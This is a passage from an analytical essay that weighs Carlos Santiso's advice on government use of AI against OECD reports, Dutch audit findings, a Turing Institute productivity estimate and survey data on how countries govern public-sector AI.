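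The audit identified weaknesses in the system, but the police did not begin to phase it out until December 2025, three and a half years later and ten years after they had introduced it. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’*, the justice minister, Van Weel (2026), told parliament that the system had helped some teams but that its exact value was unclear, and that fixing its shortcomings would take more effort than it was worth. He also said the police had received no indication of actual discrimination.

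A passing result also calls for caution, because the auditors tested whether agencies had their algorithms under control, not whether the algorithms did any good. The data-matching system for welfare payments met every requirement, yet the government told the Tweede Kamer that it had no figures on how often municipalities acted on the system's signals or whether the signals were correct.

They also warned against simply switching algorithms off. In 2020 the Dutch benefits office stopped using a risk model that took nationality into account, which the data protection authority had found discriminatory. The office then needed more people to check applications. This supports Santiso's view that governments should learn to use such tools well, since doing without them has drawbacks too.

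### Start-ups, suppliers and bargaining power

The passport-photo contract is a good test of Santiso's advice on buying from start-ups. A rich country with an experienced civil service bought an algorithm and could not check it. A small city in Honduras or Peru would probably do worse, even if it bought from a smaller supplier. Santiso also told Hunt that the govtech market "isn't mature enough yet" and that a start-up may fail while trying to work with the public sector. He meant this as a reason to help the firms, but it is equally a reason for a city to hesitate before relying on one to keep a service running.

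CAF's financial interest in his advice had grown since his 2019 column. In 2020 it published an index of govtech in Latin America, Spain and Portugal, and Santiso gave Hunt two examples of companies that would suit the bank's investment fund, a Mexican firm that tracks government payments on a blockchain and an Argentine one that helps municipalities monitor coronavirus cases. So the bank was encouraging governments to buy from the kind of company in which it planned to invest. Santiso had left by 2022, but his essay still promotes an alliance of governments interested in govtech that CAF supported. His advice may still be right, but it would be more convincing if the essay gave any evidence that cities got better or cheaper services from start-ups than from large suppliers.

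Régis and colleagues argue that an agency should establish what people need from a service, redesign the procedure and only then consider automating it, because otherwise it will build its old rules into a new system. Santiso's definition of digital government implies the same order, but his 2022 essay does not make redesign a condition for using AI.

Santiso worries that big technology companies keep smaller firms out, and he wants governments to open the market to them. In their brief, Régis and colleagues worry instead that a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, control the computing power, cloud services and language models that governments need. Buying from a start-up would not remove that dependence if the start-up builds its product on one of those models. Régis and colleagues recommend that governments negotiate together, as countries have done for vaccines, and demand audit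 rights, information about training data and the ability to move their data elsewhere.

This is a better answer to weak bargaining power, though they give no example of governments buying AI this way. Vaccines are also easier to buy jointly, because every country can use the same dose, while a benefits program has to follow national law. Collective buying would work best for things that differ little between countries, such as cloud services or standard contract terms. A joint contract might have given the Dutch passport office the right to inspect its supplier's algorithms, but the office would still have needed someone who knew how to inspect them.

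## What changed with generative AI, and does the evidence support him?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five months after Santiso's talk in Brussels. Officials who had never commissioned an AI system could now use one in a browser. Santiso did not mention generative AI in his 2022 essay for the OECD and has said little about it in his own name since, so his present view is hard to determine.

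### His own statements since ChatGPT

In June 2023 Santiso was the guest on *Unleashing the power of AI* (2023), an episode of the Oxford Policy Pod, a student podcast at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. The episode covered governments as both consumers and regulators of AI, a distinction he had drawn a year earlier. According to the programme notes, he also discussed how to regulate AI in an "agile and intelligent" way, but the notes don't include his answer.

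He also published an essay that year, *Public Governance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. A chapter of a 2025 OECD report, *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey*, cites it for the view that governments owe the public a greater duty of care than companies do. That is close to a line in the 2022 essay, where he wrote that governments must meet a higher standard of transparency and accountability.

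In August 2024 the OECD's AI website listed a short post under Santiso's name. It has the same title as a paper two of his staff wrote that June. According to its one-line summary, the post covers the benefits, risks and policy issues of AI for governments.

The latest source for his views is a notice from AOC, a Catalan public body, for a talk he was due to give in March 2025. AOC quotes him as saying that the point of digitising is "simplifying people's lives". According to AOC, he thinks AI can anticipate what citizens need and personalise services. He also worries about people excluded by digital services, wants everyone to have a usable digital identity, and recommends govtech. These ideas were all in his work by 2022, and only the examples are new, such as a govtech laboratory in Madrid and a fund in Córdoba, Argentina. The notice doesn't mention auditors or the three Ps, but it is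 too short to show that he has dropped them.

He has made no known statement on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps without a person directing each step. The OECD published many reports on AI in these years, some under his supervision, but they can't show whether he changed his mind.

### The reports he supervised

Ubaldi and Zapata wrote the June paper, *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), under Santiso's supervision, and two committees of government officials commented on the draft. The paper sorts the benefits of AI into productivity, responsiveness and accountability. Productivity combines efficiency and effectiveness from Santiso's 2022 list, and accountability is now something AI can improve as well as something governments owe when they use it. For example, a program that screens contracts may expose a corrupt mayor, but somebody still has to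 check the program. Santiso had already made the anti-corruption point in 2020, so the new list arranges old ideas more neatly.

The September 2025 report is much larger. It covers 200 uses of AI in 11 functions of government, according to CADE's *OECD publishes new report on governing with artificial intelligence in government*. Santiso's division coordinated it under his direction, and the OECD credits Jamie Berryhill and Ricardo Zapata with drafting the first three chapters. Zapata told eolas Magazine that 57 per cent of the cases aimed to automate, streamline or tailor public services, but that figure counts what the projects intended, not what they achieved. The 200 cases are also a small selection, because the United States alone had catalogued more than 2,000 federal uses.

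The OECD's *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI* sets out the report's three-part framework. *Enablers* are what an agency needs before AI can work: governance, data, digital infrastructure, skills, investment, procurement and partnerships. *Guardrails* are the laws, guidelines, risk checks and oversight that limit how it uses AI. *Engagement* means involving citizens, civil servants and other countries. Santiso's three Ps correspond to three of the seven enablers. Data, funding and infrastructure, which his essay only listed at the end, are now enablers too.

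### Is it risky not to use AI?

The 2025 report names five kinds of risk: ethical harm, technical failure, exclusion, public resistance and inaction. On inaction, the OECD argues that if a government delays, it bears costs that successful adoption would have avoided and falls further behind the private sector. In 2020, Santiso had made much the same case for going digital.

The argument is sound but incomplete. A pensions office with a six-month backlog harms people every day that it keeps its old procedure. But using the word "successful" assumes what the argument needs to show. The loss from not adopting a system is the benefit it would have brought, minus its price and its errors, so nobody can know the loss without estimating the benefit. Counting the benefit as a reason for AI and the lost benefit as a further risk of delay counts the same thing twice.

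The argument also leaves out the advantages of delay. When a technology is improving quickly, an agency that buys next year may get a better product for less money. But Santiso's preconditions, such as clean records and trained staff, keep their value whichever model the agency eventually buys, so the case against waiting is much stronger for them than for AI itself.

According to the OECD chapter, AI makes individual workers more productive, but the evidence linking this to gains for whole organisations is weak. For example, an official might draft a letter in half the time but still wait three weeks for a signature.

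It also describes a problem with paying benefits before parents apply. Norway automated its child benefit, and most families now receive it without doing anything. The average parent is better off, but the remaining families have to apply by hand, and that burden falls disproportionately on people with low incomes, who often need the money most.

### Where the 84 per cent comes from

One unusually precise-looking estimate of the benefits is that AI could automate up to 84 per cent of repetitive public-service transactions and save 1,200 person-years of work annually. AOC's *The OECD's “Governing with Artificial Intelligence” report analyzes 200 real-world use cases* repeats these figures, which come from *AI for bureaucratic productivity*, a study of the British central government by Straub, Hashem and colleagues (2024) at the Alan Turing Institute in London.

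The researchers listed 377 services, which handle about 965 million transactions a year. More than 600 million of these are checks on whether a vehicle is taxed, many of them made by cameras and insurers. The researchers then selected the 201 services in which an official has to decide something, such as whether to issue a passport, which account for 143 million transactions.

For each of the 201, a researcher read the government's web page, worked out what the office would have to do, and chose matching tasks from an international list. Filing a form counts as routine, for example, because a programmer could write down rules for it. If at least three quarters of a service's tasks were routine, the service counted as highly automatable. The services that passed handle 84 per cent of the 143 million transactions. The rest of the calculation is short:

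- 84 per cent of 143 million is about 120 million transactions.
- One minute saved on each makes 120 million minutes, or 2.0 million hours.
- A full-time employee works 36.4 hours a week for 46.5 weeks, or about 1,690 hours a year.
- 2.0 million hours divided by 1,690 is about 1,180 person-years, which the study rounds to 1,200.

The arithmetic is right, but the one-minute saving is assumed, because nobody timed officials working with and without AI. A saving of ten seconds would total about 200 person-years, and a saving of five minutes about 5,900. Straub and colleagues say they are working out what "even" one minute would be worth. AOC's summary leaves out that "if", so its readers will take the figure for a forecast.

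The 84 per cent figure measures how routine the work looks from outside, so it isn't a test of AI either. The researchers did not consult the offices that do the work. They also had no data on how much of it ordinary software already does, so some of the potential saving may have happened years ago. In a separate exercise, the researchers did consider generative AI, for 20 services with less routine work. They judged that 14 had medium potential and one had high potential, again without trying a model on any of them.

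Even at face value, 1,200 person-years is only about a quarter of one per cent of Britain's 500,000 civil servants. The true potential could be larger, because the study omits local government, the health service and the work of managing existing claims. For instance, it counts some 444,000 new claims a year for a disability benefit, but not the work of handling claims for the 1.4 million people already receiving it. The study is useful as a guide to where to look for savings.

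### What governments have measured

The broadest evidence is in the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), a chapter of the *Digital Government Outlook 2026*, which has no named link to Santiso. Only 10 of 36 countries said they had studied the financial or other impact of a particular use of AI, though the chapter's annex shows nine. Forecasts counted as studies. The annex also lists studies of AI's impact on whole sectors, the government as a whole and society, and 20 countries have done at least one study if these are included. The figure of 10 therefore slightly understates how much countries have studied AI's impact, but a country could be counted among the 20 for a forecast alone, even an optimistic one.

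Half the countries nevertheless said they based decisions to adopt AI on evidence of potential savings. The OECD asks what that evidence could be. Some of it may be sound, since a small country can learn from a Danish study without repeating it, but "evidence of potential savings" could also include a supplier's sales forecast.

The chapter does report some striking results:

| System | Reported result | What the figure leaves open |
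|---|---|---|
| Korea: drafts tender documents | 70 per cent less preparation time | How much is due to generative AI, which is one of several techniques in it |
| Iceland: chatbot on the state's main portal | Deals with 90 per cent of citizens' correspondence | How many of the answers are right |
| Brazil: screens public purchases for fraud and error | Audit processing down from 400 days to 8 | How much money the audits saved |

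Brazil's is the most convincing of the three, because a fall from 400 days to 8 is too large to be a quirk of measurement, though other changes may have contributed. In 2023 the system screened nearly 191,000 purchases and led to 203 audits of contracts worth €4.15 billion. The amount the auditors recovered or saved may be far smaller. The system supports Santiso's earlier claim that Brazilian oversight agencies use AI to find irregularities, but it provides little evidence about chatbots.

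Evidence on generative AI alone is thinner. AOC reports that chatbots with generative AI have tripled its capacity to support users of its services on the same budget. That is an excellent result if the answers are as good as before, but the agency is judging its own project and gives no error rate. In Britain, more than 20,000 civil servants took part in a trial of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work. In Microsoft's account, an employment adviser used it to help a self-employed woman advertise her business. The adviser says the woman won seven new bookings within a week, but she might have won some of them anyway.

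A better trial would randomly assign the assistant to half of a group of similar offices, then compare how many cases the two halves closed and how many mistakes they made. Asking users how much time they saved is cheaper, but people estimate this poorly, and saved time benefits the public only if officials use it well.

Unfavourable results are harder to find, partly because the OECD selected notable cases and agencies seldom publicise tools that go unused. In its chapter, the OECD does criticise a "proliferation of pilots" with little prospect of growing, which suggests that many trials end without publicity. Its survey also stops in December 2024 and omits Germany and the United States. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that US federal use had accelerated but that a handful of large agencies still accounted for much of it.

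### Have governments met his conditions?

The same OECD survey gives a rough measure of how far governments have met the conditions Santiso set in 2022, since its questions only approximately match those conditions.

| His condition | What the OECD counted | Countries, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | A strategy for AI in government | 33 |
| People | Any AI training for officials | 32 |
| Partnerships | Work with universities, companies or civil society on AI | 23 |
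| Procurement | Central support for buying AI | 21 |
| Accountability | Risk assessment required before use | 14 |
| Accountability | Audits after a system is in use | 11 |
| Accountability | A way for citizens to give feedback or complain | 8 |

Governments have mostly done what is easy to announce, such as publishing a strategy or offering an online course. These create few enemies, whereas an audit can embarrass a minister. Santiso was right to insist on accountability, but his essay barely mentions complaint channels, which are the scarcest measure. In 28 of the 36 countries, people have no dedicated way to report a program's mistake, though a person who loses a benefit because of one is often the first to notice it.

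Santiso had held up Colombia's strategy as a model, but according to the annex, by the end of 2024 Colombia reported no risk assessments, internal review committees, audits of AI systems or studies of their impact. Chile's strategy had lacked deadlines, yet Chile reported the first three, though it had no impact studies either. It was also one of only seven countries using AI across internal work, public services, policymaking and oversight. Colombia has since issued transparency rules, set up an advisory body and launched an 80-hour AI course for officials, so it may be catching up. The comparison counts against the idea that a well-designed strategy is what leads to implementation, though it covers only two countries and relies on governments' own survey answers.

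Generative AI creates a further difficulty for his scheme. The 2022 essay assumes that an agency chooses a system, buys it and answers for it, but the OECD points out that officials can now use a chatbot from a personal account, sometimes without permission. A caseworker could paste a family's file into one without any tender, contract or risk assessment. Of his three Ps, only people still offers much protection, because the safeguard is whether the caseworker knows not to do this. Most countries (27 of 36) have responded with ethical guidelines for generative AI, but only 7 have rules on who answers for misuse or errors.

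### Weak institutions and strong ones

Better models may matter less than their makers suggest if the obstacle is the institution. Régis and colleagues take roughly this view. They want governments to redesign services before automating them, and to invest in training and in teams that combine different kinds of expertise. This fits the OECD's finding that AI spreads fastest where data are available and procedures are standardised, and slowest where agencies have old computer systems and too few skilled staff.

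This argument fits Santiso's conditions well, and it is the best reason to think that his 2022 advice still applies now that the technology has changed. A language model can read a badly typed spreadsheet more easily than older software could, but it can't detect that the clerk entered the wrong address. However, the argument weakens his case for adopting AI urgently. If institutions are the bottleneck, a government with poor records loses little by postponing a chatbot while it repairs them.

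His conditions offer less protection against a government that uses AI competently for harmful purposes. The 2025 OECD chapter raises the same concern about governments turning these tools on their critics. It cites a count by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, in which 97 of 179 countries used AI for public surveillance. Because the count includes legitimate policing, it shows how common the tools are but doesn't measure abuse.

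Santiso asks for skilled staff, linked databases, capable suppliers and a determined leader, all of which would make a secret police force more efficient as well as a tax office. Only one of his requirements, accountability to independent auditors and ombudsmen, separates the two. He wrote in 2022 that AI has to work for "society and democracy", but his essay names no use of AI that a state should give up. European law bans social scoring, in which the state rates people by their behaviour or personal traits, and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. Citizens can rely on those bans only if a court is willing to enforce them against the government.
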